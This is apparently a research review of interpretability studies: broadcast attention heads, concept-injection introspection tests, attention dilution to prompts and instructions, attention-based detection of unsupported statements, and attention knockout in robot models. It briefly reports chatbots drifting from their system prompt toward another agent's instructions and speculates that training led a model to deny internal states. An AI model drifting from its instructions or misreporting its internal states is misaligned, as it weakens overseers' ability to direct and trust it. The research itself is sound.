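If concepts in J-lens form cross from one position to another, some attention heads must copy them without turning them into something else. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such heads in the model's weights alone. They combined each head's value and output matrices into a single matrix W_OV. A vector v at the source position then arrives at the destination as W_OV v, scaled by the attention weight. They scored every head in two ways:

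- **Gain.** This is the average length of W_OV v over the J-lens vectors, divided by the same average for random directions. A gain of 3 means that the head passes on J-lens vectors three times as strongly as random ones.
- **Label preservation.** For each J-lens vector, they checked how close the head's output was to the original vector compared with all the other J-lens vectors. If the output for "lightning" is closest to "lightning", the score is 1. If three other words are closer, "lightning" ranks fourth and the score is 1/4. They averaged these scores and compared the result with that for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

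They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on each measure, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1%, which they call broadcast heads. A head that ranked second on gain but 500th on label preservation would count as 500th. Most broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace layers. The J-lens vectors vary along fewer dimensions there, so one head can carry a larger share of them.

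The researchers repeated the selection for several other sets of directions. One set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps the angles between them but changes how they line up with the model's weights. The best heads for these sets scored clearly lower on both measures, so the weights seem to favor J-lens concepts in particular.

Gurnee and colleagues set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every position to find out what those heads do. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

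| Measure | All heads active | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the model reports the injected concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |
| Share of the original top 25 J-lens words still in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | None | 5% | 2% |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.09 on this task is strong evidence that the heads matter for it, because the researchers chose them before looking at the task. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since 95% of next-token predictions stayed the same. But most words in ordinary text are predictable without a concept from far back, so the 5% that changed may understate how much the heads matter when such a concept is needed.

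The second and third rows come from ordinary documents with no injection. They suggest that the same heads help move concepts the model itself forms. But the researchers removed the heads at every position, so the results are consistent with either a direct path from prompt to answer or one with several intermediate steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that J-lens vectors interact much more strongly with the attention matrices that determine what a head copies than with those that determine where it attends. This would make sense if heads often use a pointer to find the right place, since the model needn't be able to put a pointer into words.

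### An injection at one position out of ten

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) narrowed the injection to a single token. They gave the model prompts with ten labeled candidate tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked it to answer with that token's label or with "none". They looked only at the model's scores for the first token of the answer, so the model could not use words it had already written as a clue.

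They tested three models with digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal and shuffled order. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position when a concept was injected | Correct "none" when nothing was injected | Layer with the heads that select the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 24 of 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 17 of 32 |
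| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 29 of 48 |

These figures come from favorable conditions, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. Two controls support the result under those conditions. Accuracy was below chance when the researchers injected random directions of the same size. It also stayed low when they wrote the concept's name in place of the candidate token instead of injecting a vector, so the models weren't simply picking out an odd word.

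Two groups of heads at the final position contribute to the answer. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select the position. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one candidate position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position.

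The router heads attended more to the token right after the injected token, but not to the injected token itself. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to the token after a different candidate, that candidate became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

Information about the injection appears to pass from the injected token to the following token, and from there to the answer. The text is identical in both runs, so the state at the following token can differ only because that token attended to the injected one. But when the heads were redirected, the model named a candidate that had received no injection, so the heads must have copied information about which candidate it was, such as its label or place in the list. The injected concept apparently affects where the heads attend, and the token they attend to supplies the answer. The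 experiment shows that information about where a disturbance happened can reach the answer, but naming the concept requires more than that.

### An injection that remains only in the cache

The earlier example of injected "cats" comes from a project that tested both detection and naming. Its full results are in a paper by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), *Latent Introspection*. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and followed the same steps in each trial:

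1. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply.
2. They stopped adding the vector but kept the key-value cache from this first exchange.
3. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and the opening words of an answer, "The answer is".
4. They recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

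The model wrote none of the text itself, so any effect of the injection on "yes" or "no" must have come through the cache.

With a plain description of the experiment, injecting a concept barely changed the probability of "yes", which averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one across nine concepts. The researchers then added a document to the first message explaining how a transformer can carry information from earlier states, including a count of the possible paths similar to the one in the first section. The document also quoted the abstract of an earlier study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected injected concepts. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

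However, the model may not have learned anything from the explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of wording and document. They measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| How the prompt describes the experiment | Added document | Accuracy |
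|---|---|---|
| Concepts injected into activations (true) | None | 50% |
| Concepts injected into activations (true) | Explanation of how information can travel | 70% |
| Weights fine-tuned toward a concept (false) | Explanation of how information can travel | 84% |
| A concept made "more salient" in some unstated way | None | 68% |
| A concept made "more salient" in some unstated way | Meaningless Latin filler | 84% |

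A false description worked better than the true one, and meaningless filler could help as much as an explanation. The wording may affect how likely the model is to say "yes" more than it affects how much information reaches the answer.

The same prompts had different effects on two larger models. With the true description and the explanation, Qwen2.5-72B reached 89%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% without the explanation but 38% with it, mainly because it then answered "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection.

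#### What the layers show

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the model generates its answer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This pattern held across prompts. The information can therefore reach the answer position and change its state even when the model outputs "no".

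The information probably reaches the producing position before layer 48. The injection starts in layer 21, so attention can carry the altered states to later positions from layer 22 on. The injected concept could have arrived many layers before the answer took a form that the logit lens detects.

The researchers don't know what causes the drop at the end. Training may have taught the model to deny having such internal states. They cite Macar and colleagues (2026), who removed directions associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Whether the same mechanism operates in Qwen is untested.

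#### Which concept was it?

To test whether the model could identify the concept, the researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between trials so that a tendency to say "love" or "death" would not produce the right digit. They used the logit lens at layer 62 to compare the model's scores for the digits, excluding the digit for "no injection".

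They summarized the results as mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and choices unrelated to the injection would give zero. With the true description of the experiment, the result was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanation, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about four. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, like narrowing them to about three.

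This is evidence that the content of the injected concept, and not just a signal that something was unusual, reached the position where the model generates its answer. But it comes from a layer near the top, before the final drop, so it overstates how well the model names the concept in its output.

### Does the injection just push the model toward "yes"?

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Something would still have traveled through the cache, but not necessarily the concept. Zou and colleagues cite Hahami and colleagues (2025), who found that a general shift toward affirmative answers explained part of the effect when models were asked whether something had changed.

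Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this with unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and found that an injection moved the answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same increase in the odds of "yes" would barely change its probability if "yes" started out very improbable. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to the underwater question starts at 0.001%, multiplying its odds by 82 raises it to only 0.08%.

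Questions with no agreed answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because the probability of "yes" starts near 50%. A push of the same size would raise it to about 99%, but it moved by at most 8 points under the true description. A general push toward "yes" therefore can't explain most of the effect. The results for four questions that models often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", fit this conclusion less well. For these, the probability moved by up to 26 points, and under some prompts it moved more than it did for the question about the injection.

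The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. Over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase. In the ten-position task, "yes" isn't a possible answer, and a model that always chose the same label would be right only about a tenth of the time.

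### Detecting something without knowing what it is

A model may detect an injection without having access to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detection is largely independent of content. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an altered internal state from a matching change to the input text, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that general anomaly detection could account for their yes-or-no results.

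It can't explain the choice of a concept from a shuffled list, where mutual information was at least 0.52 bits under all 24 prompts. In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68. The two larger models showed no significant correlation, so detection and identification may depend on different mechanisms in those models. The gate heads, for example, could support detection without identification, since they affect whether the model reports an injection while other heads select its position.

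*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests separately whether a vision-language model can name the main object it sees in a picture, say whether it detects an injected thought, and name that thought. If the picture shows a laptop and the injected concept is an airplane, the correct answers are "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". A model that claims to see an airplane gets the source wrong, but the injected concept has clearly influenced its answer, which a single yes-or-no score would miss.

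Whether the model recognizes a concept as an injected thought doesn't matter to the question of whether the concept can reach the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing reads it when the model answers, not that the model monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues object mainly to that stronger claim.

### Guesses at common words

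When researchers start a model's reply with words such as "The thought is about the word", the model has to complete it with some word. Without an injection, Sonnet 4.5 completes it with "elephant", so if researchers had injected "elephant", a correct answer would have meant little. They need to compare the model's answer with the one it gives without an injection.

The concept list shows that correct answers can be misleading on their own. The table gives the layer-62 results for Qwen-32B, with the true description and the explanation.

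| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The model identified programming almost perfectly, but it also chose programming for many other concepts. A model that always answered "programming" would score 100% on that row, but its answers would carry no information about the injection. The results for love are better evidence, even though the model usually missed it, because it chose love eight times as often when love was injected as when another concept was. There is no sign that it identified bread or death. Mutual information accounts for these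 habits because an answer the model gives equally often for every injection adds nothing to it.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) makes a similar comparison in two other models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. The evaluators injected a concept while the model processed the question, and supplied the reply up to the quotation mark. Injecting "lightning" raised that word's rank among the possible next words from 18,967th to first in Mamba-3 and from 25,338th to first in Nemotron. Across all the concepts tested, the injected word ranked first in 49 of 101 cases in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron.

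A lucky guess can't explain a jump from 18,967th place to first. But the supplied reply already claims that the model has detected a thought, so these results measure whether the model can name the thought, not whether it can detect one. The Mamba-3 result extends the finding to another kind of model but doesn't show what attention heads do in a transformer.

### Injected concepts and the model's own concepts

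The Mamba experiment used injections eight times as large as the average state. A vector that large can show that a path exists, but a model's own concepts may be too weak to use it, or may take a different path. Strength is also hard to compare between layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that raw concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. An injection that is modest at one layer could therefore be overwhelming at another unless researchers scale it.

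The experiments with broadcast heads partly answer this concern. Removing these heads changed the J-lens readouts on ordinary documents as well as the reports of injected concepts. "Elephant" also appeared in the user's message without any injection and then in the answer, although that example doesn't show that the first appearance caused the second.

A further test, which uses only words in the text, comes from *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache. They helped to develop the theory that inspired the term "workspace layers". According to this theory, the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialized systems at once.

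Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain keeps such information active through recurrent loops, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. They suggest two possible substitutes for these loops in a transformer, which has none within a single pass. Successive layers can carry out successive steps of a computation, much as a loop would over time, and each generated word feeds back into the model as input.

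A transformer may not need to keep a concept active at every position, because later positions can attend to the one where it was stored. Gurnee and colleagues gave their model lists of unrelated words and applied the J-lens at each comma. Only about six of the words read so far appeared at any one comma, and older words dropped out as the list went on. The states at the older words were still in the cache, so later positions could still attend to them.

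Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal or a person learns to connect two events separated by a short pause. In humans, this learning seems to require awareness of the connection, while learning without a pause does not. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the J-lens, suggested a version for language models. The model receives sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Researchers then remove the J-lens part of the model's states and check whether it can still predict the last word.

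In preliminary results, removing the J-lens part made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps, but it could still complete those with no gap. If the result holds up, the model needs the J-lens form to connect a word to one further back, even when nobody has injected anything. But longer gaps may also make the task harder, so any disturbance of the same size could do more harm there. Testing a random disturbance of that size would check this explanation. Removing the J-lens part only at "violin", and then only at the last position before "river", would show whether the model needs this form where the concept starts or where it arrives.

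The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* also attacks the comparison with consciousness, calling the J-space, the set of states that a few J-lens vectors can describe, an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. The injection results don't depend on that comparison. The ten-position task and the cached-conversation experiments show information from altered prompt states reaching the answer, and neither uses the J-lens.

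## How generated words change what is read from the prompt

The cleanest injection experiments fixed the text between the prompt and the answer. When a model writes its own reply, each word it adds changes how later positions read the prompt, although the prompt's stored keys and values stay the same. The newest word helps form the query, so it affects which parts of the prompt the attention heads match. Each generated word also adds a key that competes with the prompt's keys for attention.

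Suppose a prompt lists the cities where several people live, and a model summarizing it has just written "Ben lives in". Heads in lower layers can copy "Ben" to the position of "in", and heads in higher layers can then form a query that matches Ben's entry in the cache. If the model later writes "Ana lives in", the same heads can form a query that matches Ana's entry, which has also been in the cache since the model read the prompt.

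### One attention head, worked by hand

Suppose one prompt token has a scaled score of 4 in some head, and each of k generated tokens has a score of 2. To keep the sum short, ignore the rest of the prompt. The prompt token's share of the attention is:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + k e²) = 1 / (1 + k e⁻²)

If the newest word changes the query so that the prompt token scores 6 while the k generated tokens still score 2, the prompt token's share of attention becomes 1 / (1 + k e⁻⁴).

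| Generated tokens | Share when the prompt token scores 4 | Share when it scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

With ten generated tokens, the prompt token still gets far more attention than any other single token. Each generated token gets only about 6%, but together the ten get more than half. With fifty generated tokens, the prompt token's share falls to 13%, and the new query raises it to 52%.

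The prompt token keeps at least half of the attention as long as k, the number of generated tokens, is no more than e raised to the difference between its score and theirs. A difference of 2 allows about 7 generated tokens, a difference of 4 about 55, and a difference of 6 about 403. A modest change in the query can therefore offset a lot of added text. In a real head the generated tokens have different scores, so some get little attention and a single one may take most of it.

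A prompt token's influence on the next word depends on the vectors that the head copies as well as on attention, so a 13% share of attention doesn't mean 13% of the influence. If the prompt token's vector has length 10 and each generated token's has length 0.1, the prompt token contributes 1.3 and all fifty generated tokens together contribute at most 0.09. Later layers may also not use what the head adds. And if generated positions act as relays, attention to them is an indirect way of reading the prompt.

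*Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025) shows that a higher attention weight doesn't always mean more influence on the generated token. In a task where a model had to look up a value in its prompt, attention weights among positions in the middle of the prompt were slightly higher than those from the prompt's last positions. But the gradients of the middle weights were much smaller, so small changes to them would have had much less effect on the generated token.

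### Different lookups for different words

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, followed individual heads from one generated token to the next. They hid a sentence in a long document and had five models reproduce it. At each step, they counted a head as retrieving if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model generated.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were retrieving at an average step, but 238 did so in at least one step. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both. In the other models, this overlap was between 32% and 51%. Since the prompt's keys never change and each step adds only one new key, most of this turnover must come from the queries. Some may also come from the strict definition of retrieval, which doesn't count a head that attends to a neighboring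 word in the same sentence.

Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice. After the first run they discarded the token, switched off the heads that had just been retrieving, and ran the step again. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of heads that retrieve most often on average, or the same number of random heads. Part of the drop is expected, because the method removes the heads that had found the right token. It is more informative that other heads did not make up for the loss. As the researchers switched off more of the active heads, some of the usual retrieval heads took over, but accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time twenty were off.

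The final-layer state at one step also correlated with the pattern of retrieving heads at the same step (0.97) and two steps later (0.92). Lin and colleagues interpret this as planning. But when a model is copying a sentence, the next few words are nearly certain, so the current state could predict the later pattern without any separate plan.

To copy a sentence, a model has to look one word further along in the prompt at each step. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where each generated item determines an unrelated place to look next. The prompt lists the links between the nodes of a graph, which takes thousands of tokens, and the model has to write out the path from one node to another. Each node on the path has only one outgoing link, so after writing F, the model must find the link that starts at F, which could be anywhere in the list.

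Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of single steps right with short prompts, but about 20% at 32,000 tokens. A small set of heads in layers 17 to 20 of 36 tend to attend to relevant passages. At the second step of the path, these heads usually still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, even in the longest prompts, but the amount of attention they gave it fell sharply. In the worked example, adding competitors likewise reduces the prompt token's share without changing its rank.

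Ye and colleagues tested whether the lost attention matters by strengthening it. At every step, their method finds the tokens that these heads attend to most and adds log β to those tokens' scores in all the model's heads. This multiplies those tokens' weights by β relative to the weights of the other tokens. With β at about 7.4, the score of 4 in the worked example would become 6. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three tasks.

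| Method | Path through a graph (16,000 tokens) | Reasoning over long documents (64,000 tokens) | Multiple-choice questions (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 43.4% | 61% |
| Strengthen newly chosen tokens at each step | 33% | 51.2% | 66% |
| Strengthen the same tokens throughout | 23% | 47.5% | 64% |
| Let random heads choose the tokens | 20% | 47.0% | 63% |

Choosing the tokens only once, at the start, gave less than a third of the improvement on the path task, where the relevant link changes at every step, but more than half on the multiple-choice questions, which the model answered in a few tokens. This is good evidence that a model needs different parts of the prompt as it writes, and that weak attention to the part it needs causes some of its errors.

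It doesn't explain all of them. On paths in 32,000-token prompts, the method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 21 to 33%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 1 to 2%. The competing tokens also came mainly from longer prompts. Softmax applies the same calculation to a key whether it comes from the prompt or the reply, but Ye and colleagues did not test how much a long reply dilutes attention to a short prompt.

### Attention to instructions as the text grows

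Researchers became concerned about this kind of dilution early on because chatbots gradually stopped following their instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, such as "always reply in French". In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the message to one copy with a test question and checked whether its answer followed the instruction. Averaged over 200 conversations, that copy followed its own instruction less and less, and increasingly followed the other copy's.

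They also measured the share of attention that one head in Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt in twelve conversations. The share stayed almost constant within a reply but fell sharply from one reply to the next, so most of the loss came when the other speaker's message entered the text. The steady share within a reply doesn't match the worked example, where every generated token lowers the share. The model's own words may have had very low scores in this head, or they may have taken attention from other recent words instead of the system prompt. The query may also have adjusted as the reply went on.

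Li and colleagues point out that these measurements show only that attention to the system prompt and instruction-following declined together. They also developed a way to strengthen that attention, which balanced instruction-following and general performance better than two alternatives did. This result makes it more plausible that weaker attention caused the decline, but a single attention head in a 2023 model is limited evidence.

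A later test put more generated text between an instruction and the answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer prompts either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The prompts contained constraints such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. When the models reasoned first, they generally gave less attention to the constraints while writing the answer, and they broke them more often. On IFEval, a benchmark of such prompts, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by only 0.4 points.

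*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) similarly found that longer reasoning went with poorer instruction following, and it suggests the greater distance between request and answer as one possible explanation. But *When Thinking Fails* examined models' answers and found that reasoning also often led models to add explanations or translations that broke a constraint. A model could do this while attending to the constraint as much as it would without reasoning.

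*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compared seven models and found the opposite trend, with attention to the constraints rising while the models solved math problems. This attention was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so more attention to an instruction doesn't seem to guarantee a better answer.

Part of the rise may come from how the paper measures attention. The score is the constraint's share of the tokens that receive most of the attention, divided by the constraint's share of the whole text. Suppose a constraint has 20 tokens in a text of 200 and makes up 20% of the high-attention tokens. The score is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. If the text grows to 1,000 tokens and the constraint's share of the high-attention tokens falls to 10%, the score rises to 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. Attention to the constraint has grown by this measure, even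 though its share of the high-attention tokens has halved.

### Attention as a sign of unsupported statements

If a model attends too little to its source text, it might write things that the source doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested this idea on Llama 2 models that summarized news articles and answered questions about passages. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over the tokens in the context, meaning the whole prompt, and separately over the tokens generated so far. They combined the two averages into a lookback ratio:

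lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

The lookback ratio uses averages per token, which removes most of the effect of dilution. In the worked example, the prompt token's weight is e² times that of each generated token, so the ratio is 0.88 whether there are ten generated tokens or fifty. When the new query raises the prompt token's score to 6, the ratio rises to 0.98. The ratio therefore measures how strongly the current query weights the context over the generated tokens.

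Chuang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which passages the source supported, using labels from GPT-4o. They measured its AUROC, the percent chance that it ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one. Guessing would score 50. When the passages were marked out in advance, the classifier scored 91.2 on questions and 88.8 on summaries. A classifier trained on one task and tested on the other scored 82 to 85, about the same as classifiers that used the model's full internal states. The ratio-based classifier's score across tasks fell to about 66 when it had to judge arbitrary stretches of eight tokens, as it would during generation.

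The classifier can give any head a positive or a negative weight, so its success doesn't show that attending less to the context makes a model write unsupported statements. In a further experiment, the researchers sampled eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one the classifier rated best, which raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. This result doesn't show it either, because the method chooses among continuations the model has already written and doesn't change the attention that produced them.

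In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) retested the ratio on six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They trained the detector on five models and applied it to the sixth. The average score was 51.5, hardly better than guessing. Heads with the same layer and number behaved differently in different models. Across the 1,024 such pairs in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the ratios for the same unsupported token had a correlation of 0.04.

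A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect heads with the same number to behave alike in models trained by different companies. When the researchers matched up heads with similar behavior beforehand, the score rose to 57.1. Their own detector, which ignores the order of the heads and uses the full pattern of attention, reached 65.6 without any other information. So these models share some sign of unsupported statements in their attention, but it is weak, and no fixed group of heads provides it. The six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

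### Blocking the prompt only during generation

Attention weights don't show whether a model still needs the prompt after it starts generating text. Researchers can test this by waiting until generation begins to apply attention knockout. All the prompt's states then form normally, and the knockout only stops generated positions from reading some of them. Blocking attention between two parts of the prompt while the model processes it would instead stop content from passing between those parts.

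Suppose a prompt consists of an image followed by text. If the model fails when the text tokens can't read the image, but succeeds when the generated positions can't, the text tokens must have passed on what the model needed. If it fails in both cases, the generated positions need to read the image directly.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, ran both tests on vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. OpenVLA writes its actions one token at a time, as a language model writes words. The other model, π0.5, doesn't produce its actions token by token. The table gives the average success rate with every layer blocked, across four sets of simulated tasks such as placing a pot on a stove.

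| Blocked attention | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Between image and text, during prompt processing | 0% | 40.0% |
| From actions to text, during generation | 0% | 83.1% |
| From actions to image, during generation | 23.4% | 1.0% |

OpenVLA still completed some tasks when its action tokens couldn't read the image. On tasks that depend on where objects are, its success rate fell from 75.5% to 44%. It never succeeded if the text tokens had been unable to read the image earlier. The text tokens therefore seem to relay part of what the camera shows to the action tokens. They don't relay enough for every task, since success on the longest tasks fell from 58% to 1% when the action tokens couldn't read the image.

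Some of the remaining success may also come through the first action token. If the block covers only the positions of the action tokens, the model still generates the first one from the last prompt position, which can read the whole prompt, and later action tokens can read that first token.

The complete failure without access to the text is harder to interpret, because the text tokens hold both the instruction and whatever they have copied from the image. General damage from the knockout probably did not cause the failure, since blocking only the newline token lowered OpenVLA's score by just 0.4 points.

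In π0.5, the image and text tokens can all attend to each other, so the image tokens can take in information from the instruction. Blocking the actions' access to the instruction tokens lowered performance by only 1.3 points, which suggests that the instruction mostly reaches the actions through other tokens. Blocking their access to all the text lowered it by about 14 points. The difference must involve the two formatting tokens around the instruction, either because they carry part of it or because the model needs them for another reason.

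A failure under knockout doesn't always mean that information is missing. On the longest tasks, π0.5 never succeeded when image and text couldn't read each other during prompt processing. When Shi and colleagues also blocked the actions from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. The instruction's states, formed without the image, may have led the model to the wrong actions. Shi and colleagues therefore treat their results as showing what a model needs under a particular intervention, and leave tests of what is sufficient to later work.

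### A new category replaces the old one

New text also changes which concepts appear in the states of later positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used lists of 80 words to test whether older concepts disappear because of distance or because something else replaces them. A word counted as readable at a comma if the J-lens ranked it among the top 25 in any workspace layer.

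In unrelated lists, at most about six words were readable across all these layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. Many more words were readable in lists from a single category. After the first few animals, for example, nearly all 80 on the list were readable, including those the model had not reached yet.

The researchers then changed the category partway through the list. When eight colors followed eight animals, color words dominated the readout after the first color, and most of the animals had disappeared from it. In lists made of four blocks of twenty words, each category remained readable to the end of its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next. A word from early in a block could therefore stay readable for many more tokens than a new category needed to clear it.

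This rules out distance alone as the cause, but it doesn't show that the model tracked each word. Animals the model had not yet read also appeared in the readout, so "shark" may have stayed there only because the animal category was still active. The unrelated lists are less of an exception than they seem, because almost every word in them starts a new category.

The lists show what a position holds when no older word is specifically needed. A later query can still retrieve an older word from that word's own position, much as the model retrieves a distant link in the path task.

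The model read these words rather than generating them, but its states depend only on the text and the weights, so they would be the same if the model had written the same list with the same formatting around it. The experiment can't show how often a model's own writing changes category this abruptly. The prompt's concepts might remain readable for a long time in a reply that stays on the prompt's subject, and stop being readable within a few words in one that digresses. To find out, researchers would have to apply the J-lens throughout replies that the model wrote itself.

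## What earlier generated positions carry without saying it

Researchers have taken such readouts for one simple kind of reply, in which the model copies a sentence while holding an unrelated concept in mind. The copied words never mention the concept, so if it still appears in the states at those words, it must have come from earlier internal states and not from anything the model has written.

### Holding a concept while copying a sentence

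Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt told them not to think about the word. To get a vector for each word, Lindsey recorded the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. Lindsey then compared this vector with the state at each token of the copied sentence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

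About two thirds of the way through the layers of Claude Opus 4.1, the states strongly resembled the "aquariums" vector on some tokens when the model was told to think about the word. When it was told not to, the resemblance was weaker but still slightly above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept faded to its baseline level by the final layer, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote. In the terms used earlier, the concept was decodable at these positions but not in use or spoken.

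Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so comparing them shows the effect of the instruction but not of the word's presence. A replication on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, therefore added a third prompt that never mentioned the word. With the instruction to think about the word, the concept rose above this no-mention baseline from about layer 30 and leveled off above layer 40. With the instruction not to, it barely exceeded the baseline. In 712 of 2,500 replies to the first instruction, the model changed the sentence, mostly by working the concept into it. The analysis had to leave those replies out to exclude the text route, but this probably removed some of the strongest cases.

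On the cosine measure, the effect in Gemma was small compared with the variation among unrelated concepts. Another measure separated the prompts far more clearly. One model, trained to describe internal states in words, produced descriptions, and a second model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each one referred to the concept. Scores averaged 54 per token with an instruction to think about the word, 1 with an instruction not to, and 0.04 with no mention of it. A broader replication found the effect in all 14 open-weight models tested, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The mechanism is therefore probably simple enough for a small model to learn.

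### Arithmetic during copying, and the effect of a mention

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens for a similar test. The earlier example of "orange" at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly" comes from this experiment. In another version, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence about a painting. The readout at "ook" showed "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers, "nine" in higher layers, and "seven" in still higher ones. One position therefore held the steps of a calculation unrelated to the next word.

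When a prompt mentioned the target without asking the model to do anything with it, the target appeared in the lens on most trials, for both the categories and the arithmetic. Explicitly telling the model to concentrate on the target made it appear only a little more often. Telling the model not to think about the target made it appear about as often as a mention did, but telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often.

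These results seem to conflict with those from Gemma, where the instruction not to think about a word left almost no trace of it. The way of counting may explain part of the difference. The J-lens experiment counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at even one layer and one copied token, whereas the Gemma averages cover whole sentences. But the highest score in each Gemma reply also differed greatly, averaging 91 with the instruction to think about the word and 10 with the instruction not to. The models, or the methods of reading their states, must therefore differ as well.

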